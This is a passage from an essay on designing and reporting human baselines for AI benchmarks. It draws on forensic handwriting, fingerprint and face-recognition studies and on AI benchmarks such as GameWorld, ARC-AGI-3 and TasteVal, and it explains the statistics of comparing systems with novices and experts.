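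An evaluator can make the novice and expert groups comparable by pairing each expert with a novice of the same age and education, by recruiting both groups with the same mix of ages and degrees, or by adjusting the scores statistically afterwards. All three methods work only for characteristics that somebody has measured.

Matching can also go too far. If the evaluator accepts only novices who know as many medical terms as physicians do, most of them will be nurses, pharmacists or medical students. The gap between novices and physicians will then shrink because these novices already have part of the expertise. It makes sense to match on what people had before the training, or would have had without it, and not on what the training gave them.

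Test conditions need the same attention. Burnell and colleagues propose that people and AI systems should get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and access to tools. Tools matter most on tests of knowledge, where a search engine can make a hard question easy. If the system can search the web and the novices can't, the novices may score low only for that reason. The novices in Zhang's biology study were therefore given internet access.

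The fair time limit for novices depends on the claim. Equal time is fair if the claim is about how well people do in an hour. But if the claim is that novices cannot do the task at all, a limit that suits experts may stop novices who would have succeeded more slowly. Giving novices several times as long tests that claim more strictly, and recording when each one finishes lets the evaluator report results for both time limits.

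Unfamiliar equipment can also distort the comparison. If a novice fails a computer task because the buttons are confusing, the failure doesn't measure the skill being tested, so both groups should practise on a few unscored tasks first.

People who volunteer to try out a new test are often good at tests, so it is easy to overlook a novice group's general ability. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives an example from the first ARC benchmark, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Only two people provided the early human scores on the hidden tasks used in competitions, and they got 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* notes that highly intelligent people could solve more than 97% of the tasks without much effort. Such scores show that the puzzles are solvable without special training, but a typical adult might do much worse. Outside researchers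 later tested more people, but their results were hard to compare because the participants, their motivation, the time allowed and the interface differed.

### Paying laypeople to try harder

Professionals, unlike volunteers, have a reputation to protect when their skill is tested. Moshe Kam and colleagues examined whether this could explain a gap between experts and novices.

*Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997) tested whether professionals are better than laypeople at comparing handwriting. Each participant compared 144 pairs of handwritten documents and decided whether the same person had written both. The 105 professionals came from three regions of the United States, and the 41 laypeople had a similar level of education. The laypeople wrongly matched 38.3% of the documents to another person's writing, compared with 6.5% for the professionals.

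Professionals and laypeople were about equally good at recognising documents by the same person, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona noted in *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002). The professionals did better because they were less likely to match documents by different people. On a test with only true matches, laypeople would have done about as well as professionals, and so would somebody who answered "match" every time.

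Kam and colleagues had paid the laypeople by results. A correct match earned $25, a wrong match cost $25, and failing to match two documents by the same writer cost $10. These amounts encouraged effort, but they also made it worth declaring a match in doubtful cases. If a layperson thinks there is a probability p that one person wrote both documents, declaring a match earns 25p − 25(1 − p) dollars on average, or 50p − 25. Declaring no match loses 10p on average. A match is therefore the better bet whenever

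50p − 25 > −10p, or p > 25/60, about 42%.

A layperson who thought two documents probably came from different people could still do better by calling them a match. A careful examiner would have rejected the same pair, because the test defined a match by a professional standard that requires at least strong probability. Some of the gap might therefore have come from a difference in caution rather than skill.

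The follow-up, *Effects of monetary incentives on performance of nonprofessionals in document-examination proficiency tests* (1998), gave the test to 132 more laypeople under four payment schemes, one of them the original. The four groups' scores did not differ statistically significantly, and Kam and colleagues concluded that laypeople's performance was relatively insensitive to the scheme. With about 33 people per scheme, the study could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a scheme that removed most of a gap of more than 30 points.

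*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001) applied the same idea to signatures. Participants compared six genuine signatures with six of unknown origin, without knowing how many of the latter were forged. The laypeople worked under three payment schemes, but their results still differed significantly from the examiners'.

These studies make lack of payment an unlikely explanation for the gap in handwriting tests, but they don't show whether the same is true of other tasks. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that paying for performance most often had no effect on the average result, but often helped in judgement tasks where more effort produces better answers. An evaluator who doubts the novices' effort can copy the 1998 design and vary the payment.

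The choice of documents also affects the gap between laypeople and professionals. Durina and Caligiuri pointed out that earlier studies had used handwriting from a very varied group of people, which probably made it easier for laypeople to tell the writers apart. Durina (2016) reported that when laypeople and professionals examined writing from a more uniform group, laypeople had an error rate of about 39% and professionals about 3%.

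### Fingerprints that look alike

The same pattern is clearer with fingerprints. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) compared 37 qualified examiners from five Australian police organisations with 37 undergraduates. Each participant saw 36 pairs of prints and judged whether the two prints in each pair came from the same person.

The researchers made the "crime-scene" prints themselves, so they knew who had left each one. In 12 of the 36 pairs, both prints came from the same person. Another 12 paired the crime-scene print with a lookalike from somebody else, and the last 12 paired it with a random print from somebody else. For each lookalike, they searched Australia's national fingerprint database and took the highest-ranked wrong print they could obtain. Every crime-scene print appeared in all three kinds of pair for different participants, so no kind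 had clearer crime-scene prints than the others.

The students wrongly declared a match for 245 of the 444 lookalike pairs (55.2%), and the examiners did so for three (0.7%). Somebody who always answered "different" would have made no errors on these pairs, so the examiners' low error rate is little evidence of skill on its own. But they also recognised 92.1% of the true matches, all of which that strategy would have missed. The mean of their accuracy rates on true matches and lookalikes is 95.7%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

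Tangen and colleagues tested equal numbers of experts and novices and gave them the same prints and response scale, but did not match them on age, work experience or motivation. The novices were students who took part for course credit, which could have affected their performance. In experiments on statistical reasoning that Brase, Fiddick and Harries published in 2006, students who received course credit did about 20 percentage points worse than students who received money. If payment had helped the fingerprint novices by the same amount, they would still have wrongly matched about 35% of the lookalikes. The gap between novices and experts was 54 points, which is large enough to remain despite several imperfections in the matching.

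The task was somewhat artificial because participants could not answer "inconclusive", as examiners often do at work. The 0.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often examiners make mistakes in real cases. Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy (2014), in *Human Matching Performance of Genuine Crime Scene Latent Fingerprints*, replaced the simulated prints with real ones and again found examiners far more accurate than novices. Corbett (2024) reports that later studies have consistently found the same.

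The lookalike pairs are the most useful part of this design for testing AI systems. Novices can often handle a specialist's ordinary cases, so a test made up of ordinary cases may show little difference between novices and experts. The evaluator has to include the cases that untrained people get wrong and report those results separately.

### A better control group than students

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues dealt with the matching problem by adding a second control group. They gave a difficult face identification test to three groups of specialists. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article from UNSW, the university of one of the researchers, describes these groups. Examiners write reports on faces for courts. Reviewers make quicker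 decisions, for example when checking visa applications. Super-recognisers have a natural talent for identifying faces.

The control groups were undergraduates and fingerprint examiners. All three groups of face specialists were more accurate than both control groups, although individuals varied widely.

If the face examiners had outscored only the students, skill with faces might not have been the reason. The examiners were probably older, had spent years comparing images, and knew that a wrong identification can put an innocent person in prison. Fingerprint examiners share most of these characteristics, including a reason to take a forensic test seriously, but they don't specialize in faces. A gap between the two groups of examiners is therefore much better evidence of skill with faces.

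Specialists in a neighbouring field can serve as novices if their own skill does not carry over much to the task, which seems to be the case here. In other experiments, fingerprint examiners were better than novices at spotting the odd fingerprint in a display, but no better at spotting an upside-down male face among upside-down female faces.

Face examiners may have had a talent for faces before they chose the job, and comparing them with fingerprint examiners cannot rule that out. The super-recognisers show that talent alone can be enough to match examiners' performance. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports results for seven of them on two tasks based on professional work. The first task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and super-recognisers averaged 97%, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. The second was modelled on the work of passport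 officers, who look for one person among several candidates, and the averages were 76%, 69% and 46%, in the same order.

The super-recognisers did significantly better than the students on both tasks, but their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant. With only seven super-recognisers, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale to express their judgements, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers.

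Super-recognisers complicate the definition of a novice. A screening question about training would put them in the novice group, where a few of them could raise the average score noticeably. It would be misleading to conclude either that ordinary people can identify faces as well as a forensic examiner or that only trained people can. The evaluator should publish each novice's score along with the average, so that readers can see whether everybody did moderately well or a few people did extremely well.

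Phillips and colleagues also scored face recognition algorithms. The algorithms date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

### Why a gap is weak evidence and its absence is strong evidence

Medical educators often check a new test by giving it to staff physicians and trainees. If the physicians score higher, the educators take this as a sign that the test measures clinical skill. Researchers call this a known-groups comparison. It is weak evidence because physicians and trainees also differ in age, confidence, vocabulary, familiarity with hospital routines and much else, and a test of any of these would produce the same gap. One example is the medical education researcher Geoff Norman's "grey hair index". Counting grey hairs would also separate the two groups without measuring clinical skill.

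The objection also applies to tests of AI systems. Suppose physicians beat laypeople by 30 points on a set of written cases, and a language model scores as high as the physicians. If the laypeople did worse mainly because they did not understand the terminology, the model may have matched the physicians' vocabulary without matching their judgement.

The absence of a gap is much more informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a test measures diagnostic skill and that it measures something else. If it measures diagnostic skill, experts will almost certainly outscore novices, say with probability 95%. If it measures something else, experts will probably still outscore novices because of their other advantages, say with probability 80%. The evaluator can then update using Bayes' rule:

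- After finding a gap, the probability that the test measures diagnostic skill is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%.
- After finding no gap, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

The evaluator's opinion changes a lot if the test shows no gap, but hardly at all if it shows one. The exact figures are invented, but this asymmetry holds whenever experts would probably win for other reasons too.

The differences between groups that make a gap in their scores hard to interpret mostly favour the experts, who tend to be better educated, more motivated and more used to the material. If the novices do as well despite these disadvantages, the case against the expert-only claim is stronger than it would have been with perfectly matched groups. In Goldberg's study, for example, the psychologists had these advantages and still did no better than the secretaries.

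When novices score as well as experts, an evaluator should still check three things before concluding that novices can do the task. The test may have been too hard for anyone, and if both groups scored near chance for that reason, the result shows only that matching the experts on this test is no achievement. The experts may also have been poorly chosen, which has to be addressed when recruiting them. Finally, the sample has to be large enough to detect the gap one would expect if only experts could do the task, and Leli and Filskov's 24 cases were too few for that.

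When experts outscore novices, closer matching between the groups helps rule out explanations other than expertise. The comparison with fingerprint examiners did this for faces. Trainees can also be a useful comparison group because they have chosen the same career as the experts and usually have similar interests and education. In the 1997 handwriting study, the trainees' results differed from both the professionals' and the laypeople's. If scores rise with training among people who have all chosen the same work, interest in the subject is less likely to explain the rise. But scores could also rise because people who do badly leave before they qualify, so the most convincing design would test the same people before and after training.

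*The importance of assessing both expert and non-expert populations* points out that, when selecting people, an employer without results from non-experts can't tell how much of an expert's performance comes from practice and how much was there at the start.

### One novice and one expert

Few AI benchmarks have novice groups as carefully chosen as those in the forensic studies. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including *Tetris*, *Pac-Man* and *Minesweeper*. It used one novice and one expert, both postgraduate students in computer science. The novice had never seen the games or tasks, while the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls.

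Each player and AI agent could take at most 100 actions per task. The novice completed 94 tasks (55.3%), the expert completed 131 (77.1%), and the best AI agent completed 36 (21.2%).

The two players were well matched in education, the number of actions and the tasks they faced, and the expert did better in all five types of game. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 32 points for the gap of nearly 22 points. But this interval only accounts for the choice of tasks, so it applies only to the same two people playing other tasks of the same kind. Even for that it is probably too narrow, because tasks from the same game resemble each other.

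The interval doesn't show how much novices vary, because each group had only one person. Perhaps the expert had always been better at video games, and another pair of students would have shown no gap or a much larger one. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that the best agents tested did far worse than one particular beginner with the same number of actions, but not a claim about novices in general. "Expert" also means less here than in forensic science, since this player had prepared for the games but had not spent years on them.

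*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a way to store every screen they had seen and look at it again in detail. With this addition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has already beaten the *GameWorld* novice. It also beat the median human score on ten browser games from another benchmark, AI GameStore. The median is the more informative comparison because it does not depend on one student's ability.

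### Members of the public

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a much larger human comparison. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. During development, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

The designers tried to make expertise irrelevant by leaving out words, numbers and familiar symbols and relying on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. They also required that programs pressing buttons at random fail every level after the introductory one, even with a million actions. If members of the public can solve a game that random play cannot, the game must require some ability, but not an expert's.

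The ARC Prize Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is partly because a game had to meet a standard for human performance to enter the benchmark. The figure also doesn't mean that each person solved every game. There were about seven attempts per candidate game. If each attempt at a game had only a 30% chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would still succeed 92% of the time. The figure shows that people without special training can solve the games, but not how well a typical person would do.

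In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1% on the benchmark. Han and colleagues later reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with their addition, scored 100.00 on the 25 public games. The scoring compares how many actions a system needs with how many first-time human players need. Claude Opus 5 used 7,302 actions in total, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

This is good evidence that the system can learn these 25 games in fewer actions than people who are new to them, but not that it performs at expert level, because everyone in the baseline was a beginner. Someone who had practised similar puzzles for months might also need far fewer than 17,135 actions. The benchmark also cannot show that the system does something only experts can do, because it includes only games that untrained people can solve.

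A low score would have been just as informative. When an AI system fails at something members of the public can do, researchers don't need an expert group to show that it falls short of ordinary human ability. Public baselines are most useful for finding such weaknesses.

### A representative sample

Both *GameWorld* and *ARC-AGI-3* tested whoever was available. Burnell and colleagues instead propose testing a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education, which would let an evaluator estimate how a whole population performs. For each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, they would report the percentage of the sample that a system outscores, rather than rely on a single average, which can hide large differences between people.

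The exact cutoff matters less at the top of the human range. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their example of very high performance. They note that requiring a system to match the best person in the sample would be stricter, but the best score depends heavily on who took part, and its uncertainty is hard to calculate. They add that even a well-chosen sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

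Such a sample contains too few specialists to serve as an expert group, but it could make a good novice group. For a test on chest X-rays, the evaluator could exclude the few people who read them professionally and use the rest to measure how educated people without that training perform. In a large sample, the evaluator could also look at the top-scoring tenth separately. If even they do little better than someone giving the same answer every time, the claim that only experts can do the task has passed a hard test. If some of them score as high as the radiologists, the evaluator can look for what they have in common and test more people like them.

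The main weakness of a representative sample is low motivation. Someone who really wanted to do the task would spend a weekend learning about X-rays, but most people in the sample have no reason to. The sample's scores therefore measure how well people do when a researcher asks them to take a test, which may be much worse than a determined novice could do with time and a search engine.

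## Expert groups and the comparison with them

To show that a system performs at expert level, an evaluator has to compare it with people who are demonstrably good at the task, and a professional title doesn't guarantee that skill. The clinical psychologists in Goldberg's study did no better than secretaries at detecting brain damage from drawings, and Tetlock's experts did little better than random guessing. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how the evaluator chooses the experts, what resources they get and which of their scores becomes the baseline.

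### Who counts as an expert

Credentials, such as a doctorate or a licence to practise, are the easiest evidence of expertise to check. They show that a person once met a standard, often in a much wider field than the test covers. Years of experience relate more closely to the task, but people learn little from practice if they never find out whether they were right. For example, a radiologist who never hears what the surgeon found may keep making the same mistake.

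Many evaluations combine the two criteria. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on 108 questions about laboratory protocols that contain a serious error, and compared them with 19 scientists who had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. These requirements exclude people who know biology only from books, but may still include scientists who have never used the kind of protocol in question.

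Measured performance is the most direct evidence, but a short screening test measures luck as well as skill. Suppose physicians' true accuracy on some task averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an evaluator screens candidates with 20 questions. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. Real differences in accuracy would then account for only 5² / (5² + 11²), or about 17%, of the variance in scores, and a physician who scores 75% would average only about 63% on new questions. With 200 screening questions, the same score predicts about 70%. Even then, the evaluator should calculate the baseline from fresh questions, because luck has inflated the screening scores of those who passed.

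### Subfield, tools, time and pay

Experts often specialize in only some of the topics a test covers. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, microbiologists average 71.2% on one topic in their primary specialization and 58.3% on another topic. Their baseline would therefore vary by up to 13 points with the mix of questions.

One solution is to give each expert only questions from their own subfield, as SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models' knowledge of biology, often does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a score of 31% is enough to beat the median biologist on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with several groups of viruses. Those biologists answered subsets of the test tailored to their expertise. The models in the report scored between 48.3% and 61%.

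Giving each expert a subset of questions tailored to their expertise helps the experts, because none of them has to answer questions about unfamiliar viruses. A model that still beats them has therefore passed a stricter test. But the experts and the model then answer different sets of questions, and some subsets may be harder than others. The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the model separately on each expert's subset.

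The experts also need the tools they would normally use. The experts in Zhang's study had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Without the ban on language models, the baseline might have measured how well the experts used AI. The ban on colleagues means the baseline measures specialists working alone, which some specialists rarely do.

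Experts are expensive, and many have little reason to care about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests strong incentives. In its invented example, the evaluators pay participants $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and ask them afterwards how hard they tried. If experts rush or lose interest, the baseline is too low and the system looks more capable than it is. This exaggerates the danger in a safety test and the product's abilities in an advertisement.

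### What a report on a human baseline should contain

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. Drawing on research on measurement and AI evaluation, they drew up a checklist for designing, conducting and reporting baselines, and applied it to each one. They found poor documentation and a lack of rigour in the methods.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work for several common problems. Samples are often too small. Recruitment can favour certain kinds of expert, for instance if all the experts come from one research group. Evaluators sometimes shorten or change the test for human participants to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. Some reports say that a model is "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were.

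The standard sets out what a developer should publish about the baseline for a chemical or biological test. A report can meet a minimum or earn full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, field, and education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
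| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details that support the reason, and the main uncertainties in the alternative |

A developer may have a good reason to leave humans out of the comparison, such as legal restrictions or a task on which weaker models have already far outscored experts. It can instead compare the model with other models or ask experts in advance which scores would worry them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that comparing models only with one another can hide how capable they have all become.

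Full credit means only that the developer has described the baseline properly. A report could earn it with a weak baseline, such as five tired physicians who answered questions outside their specialties.

### Average, best or somewhere between

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that on most biology benchmarks, AI systems scored below the expert baselines in early 2023 and later clearly exceeded them. Whether a system that beats the average expert counts as expert-level depends on which other experts it must beat.

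OpenAI's test on laboratory protocols had two expert baselines: the median scientist's score of 42% and the scientists' consensus score of 54%. A consensus can beat most of the individuals in it because people often make different mistakes. Every model in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* scored below both baselines. A later model that scored 48% would beat the median scientist but not the consensus.

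A percentile gives more information than an average because it shows how many of the experts a system outscored. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work with viruses. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Of the other models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this.

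A model that outscores every expert in a sample may still score below others in the profession. If 30 randomly chosen virologists all score below a model, up to about 10% of virologists could still outscore it, by the same calculation used for groups of novices who all failed. Experts who volunteer or are recruited through personal contacts are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger.

Percentiles are also unreliable when some experts answer very few questions. On another SecureBio test, of very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one who had answered only two questions. A person with a 50% chance on each question would get both right a quarter of the time. The evaluator should set a minimum number of questions per expert before looking at the results, since dropping only the experts who beat the model would guarantee that the model ranks first.

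Two groups with the same average can also differ in ways that matter in practice. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked AI models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They recruited one group of experts to write the questions and another to answer them, so nobody in the baseline group answered their own questions. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%.

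Some models therefore beat the experts on average, but the experts knew which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered hard to predict without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered easy. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they judged the outcome to be. A laboratory that acted only on predictions of outcomes judged easy to predict would do far better with the experts.

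### A diagnostic test without reference books

A single comparison with physicians involves many decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), illustrates this with a test built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a diagnosis. One language model answers the questions from the case file, and another judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would stay largely the same.

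Microsoft's system uses a language model to simulate five doctors who debate what to do next. Its most accurate version reached 85.5% accuracy, and a much cheaper version reached about 80%. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, which is the basis for the claim that the system was four times as accurate.

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. None took part as a specialist in the disease at issue, although a generalist who saw one of these cases might well refer the patient to such a specialist.

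Nori and colleagues also told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This ban was reasonable because the cases were online, and a search could have turned up the answer. But it also removed resources that physicians use at work, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The AI system had no search engine in the test either, but its underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of text, so the physicians and the system had very different access to medical knowledge under the same rules.

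The physicians had no time limit but were supposed to complete as many cases as possible during the study, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

It's unclear how much these conditions lowered the physicians' scores. If normal resources had doubled their accuracy to 40%, the system would still have been far ahead. If referral to the right specialist had raised it to 80%, the gap would have almost disappeared. The study could have helped to settle the question by also testing generalists with an offline library of textbooks and guidelines, and specialists who saw only cases from their own field.

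The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the headline scores for the AI systems covered all 304. This difference probably did not favour the AI systems, because they tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

The best physician scored 41%, below the 49.3% of GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. That physician's score may also partly reflect luck. If all 21 physicians had a true accuracy of 20% and each saw 36 cases, the study's average, the highest score would average about 33%. The best of many random guessers scores above chance for the same reason. A baseline taken from the best expert therefore rises with the number of experts and falls with the length of the test, even if nobody's skill changes.

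The study supports the claim that the system was better than unaided generalists at diagnosing rare and difficult cases. It does not show how the system compares with specialists or a hospital team. It can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a disease in a healthy patient, because it included no healthy patients.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A score of 70% may be excellent on one task and poor on another. A rescaled score makes results from different tasks comparable by setting the naive baseline to 0 and the expert baseline to 1:

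rescaled score = (y − naive) / (expert − naive)

Here y is the system's score. Suppose a weak solution to a programming task scores 60 points, the expert scores 80, and a system scores 75. The rescaled score is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75, so the system's score is three-quarters of the way from the weak solution's score to the expert's. A system that scored 85 would get 1.25.

The formula also works when lower numbers are better. If the weak solution has an error of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the system 4.25, the result is (−0.75) / (−1.0), again 0.75. The chance correction for multiple-choice tests is a special case that uses the expected score from guessing as the lower baseline and a perfect score in place of the expert's.

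Rescaling can make a trivial difference look important. In the invented diagnostic test, naming the most common disease scored 38%, the model 40% and the physicians 41%. The gap between the two baselines is only three percentage points, and the margin of error on the model's score was nearly five points. Yet the model's rescaled score is (40 − 38) / (41 − 38), or 0.67, which makes it appear two-thirds of the way to expert level. An evaluator should publish the original scores as well, and avoid rescaling when the two baselines are close together.

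### TasteVal

*TasteVal* uses this formula to compare AI models with human researchers on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. To keep programming skill from affecting the result, the person or model being tested only describes experiments. A separate AI system, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It does the same for humans and models and has no information about which it is working for.

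Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one powerful graphics processor or 120 hours in total. The benchmark's developers ran each of 20 models six times per task, although two models refused one of the tasks. The 24 human experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They worked for a median of 67 hours, and each attempt cost an average of $9,123, including salaries. An attempt by the best model cost $282, which helps to explain why there were many more model attempts than human attempts.

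The benchmark reports two comparisons, the rescaled final score and the compute multiplier. The multiplier measures how much less computing a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert baseline takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Rescaled final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
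| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Expert baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Claude Opus 5.5 reached results comparable to the experts' with less than half the computing. Its final results were 14% further above the naive baseline than the experts', not 2.3 times as good. The multiplier for the newest models is indirect. The developers compared them with Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, then converted the result using models they could measure against both Claude Opus 5 and the experts.

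### The best of two or three experts

The baseline is the best of at least two expert attempts at each task, so it depends on how many experts tried the task. Experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task. If the experts on a task come from the same pool, another expert from that pool would have a 1/3 chance of beating the best of two attempts and a 1/4 chance of beating the best of three, so many qualified people could probably beat the baseline.

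More attempts would have raised the best expert result. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier would probably have been above 2.3 against a typical expert and below 2.3 against the best of ten.

The comparison is also demanding because it sets the model's average over its runs against the best human attempt. To calculate the compute multiplier, *TasteVal* takes, for each score, the human attempt that reached it with the least compute. This baseline can be more efficient than any single expert, because one expert may have used the least compute to reach the low scores and another to reach the high ones.

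On the other hand, the experts may have needed time to adjust to the unusual arrangement. An automatic check rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposed experiments per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions were incomplete. The share of rejected experiments was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections did not use any of the 40 hours, so they probably had little effect on the result, but an unscored practice task would have removed the doubt.

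### What the interval from 1.15 to 4.37 leaves out

*TasteVal* calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study. A computer draws eight tasks at random from the benchmark's eight, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws runs the same way within each task and recalculates the multiplier. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results from 1,000 repetitions.

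The interval is wide mainly because the multipliers for single tasks often differ by factors of ten or more. With so few tasks, the average can depend heavily on one of them, even though the benchmark uses the geometric mean, which dampens extreme values. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task, which left seven. If a model had a multiplier of 1 on six tasks and 100 on the seventh, its overall multiplier would be 100^(1/7), or about 1.9. A reader might conclude that the model was generally almost twice as efficient as the experts, when it had matched them on six tasks and found a shortcut on one.

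The bootstrap resamples the tasks and the model's runs but keeps the expert results fixed. The interval therefore does not account for the chance that other experts would have set a different baseline, even though the experts' results varied widely.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of experts could matter. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the published interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.34. Suppose that replacing the experts would typically change a task's baseline by a factor of 2.3, or 0.85 on that scale. Over eight tasks, this adds a standard error of 0.85/√8, or 0.30. The combined standard error is √(0.34² + 0.30²), or about 0.45, and the interval widens to roughly 0.9–5.6, which includes 1, the value for equal efficiency. The factor of 2.3 is a guess, but the calculation shows that the evidence for beating even this expert baseline is weaker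 than an interval starting at 1.15 suggests.

### Uncertainty from questions and from people

The same issues arise in ordinary question-and-answer tests, where the calculation is simpler. The most efficient design gives the system and the experts the same questions, because the analyst can then compare their results question by question.

Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 questions right and an expert gets 66. If the analyst treats these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the four-point gap extends 13 points either way. But suppose both got 60 questions right and both got 24 wrong. Those 84 questions do not favour either of them. The system alone was right on 10, and the expert alone on 6. With b and c for these two numbers and n for the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is

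√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This comes to √(16 − 0.16) / 100, or about 4 percentage points, so the interval extends only 8 points either way but still includes zero.

Nori and colleagues used a related method, the paired permutation test, to compare versions of AI systems on the same cases. A computer goes through the cases, randomly swapping the two results or leaving them alone, then recalculates the gap between the two overall scores. It repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often a gap as large as the real one would occur by chance. In the example with 100 questions, the system would come out at least four points ahead by chance about 23% of the time.

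These methods account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, which published margins of error sometimes leave out. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, based on at least ten runs. With 322 questions, the choice of questions alone produces a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or 2.8 points. The ±0.3 must therefore cover only variation between runs on the same questions. A new set of similar questions could easily change the score by several points.

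The choice of experts adds uncertainty to that from the choice of questions. Suppose ten experts and a system answer 100 questions. The gap between the system and the experts' average varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 40 points, which contributes a standard error of 40/√100, or 4 points. The experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points, which contributes 12/√10, or 3.8 points. The combined standard error is √(4² + 3.8²), or 5.5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 11 points on either side of the measured gap.

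With 10,000 questions, the first part would almost disappear, but the interval would still extend more than 7 points either way because there are only ten experts. An analyst may leave out the second part only if the claim is about those ten people, not about "physicians" or "virologists" in general.

### Showing that a system is no worse than experts

A non-significant difference between a system and the experts does not show that they perform equally. GPT-6 Astra's compute multiplier was 1.60, and its interval includes 1, so the difference from the expert baseline is not significant. But the interval also includes 0.77, which would mean that the model needed 30% more computing than the experts, and 3.02, which would mean that it needed a third as much.

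*TasteVal* also compared Claude Opus 4.8 running with the separate programming system and doing everything itself. The ratio of the two compute multipliers was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, and the developers called the two "statistically indistinguishable". That is accurate, but the data would also fit a loss of almost a third. If the developers had decided beforehand that a loss of more than 20% would matter, the result would have been inconclusive, because 0.69 is below 0.80.

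In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator chooses a margin before seeing any results. The margin is the largest shortfall that would still count as performing about as well as the experts. The system passes only if the 95% interval for the gap excludes every shortfall of that size or larger.

In an invented example, the evaluator sets the margin at 5 percentage points. The system and 16 specialists all diagnose the same 400 cases. The specialists average 78% and the system gets 77%, so the gap is −1 point. The gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of 30 points, which contributes 30/√400, or 1.5 points. The specialists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, which contributes 4/√16, or 1 point. The standard error is √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8 points, and the interval is

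−1 ± 1.96 × 1.8, or −4.5 to +2.5 points.

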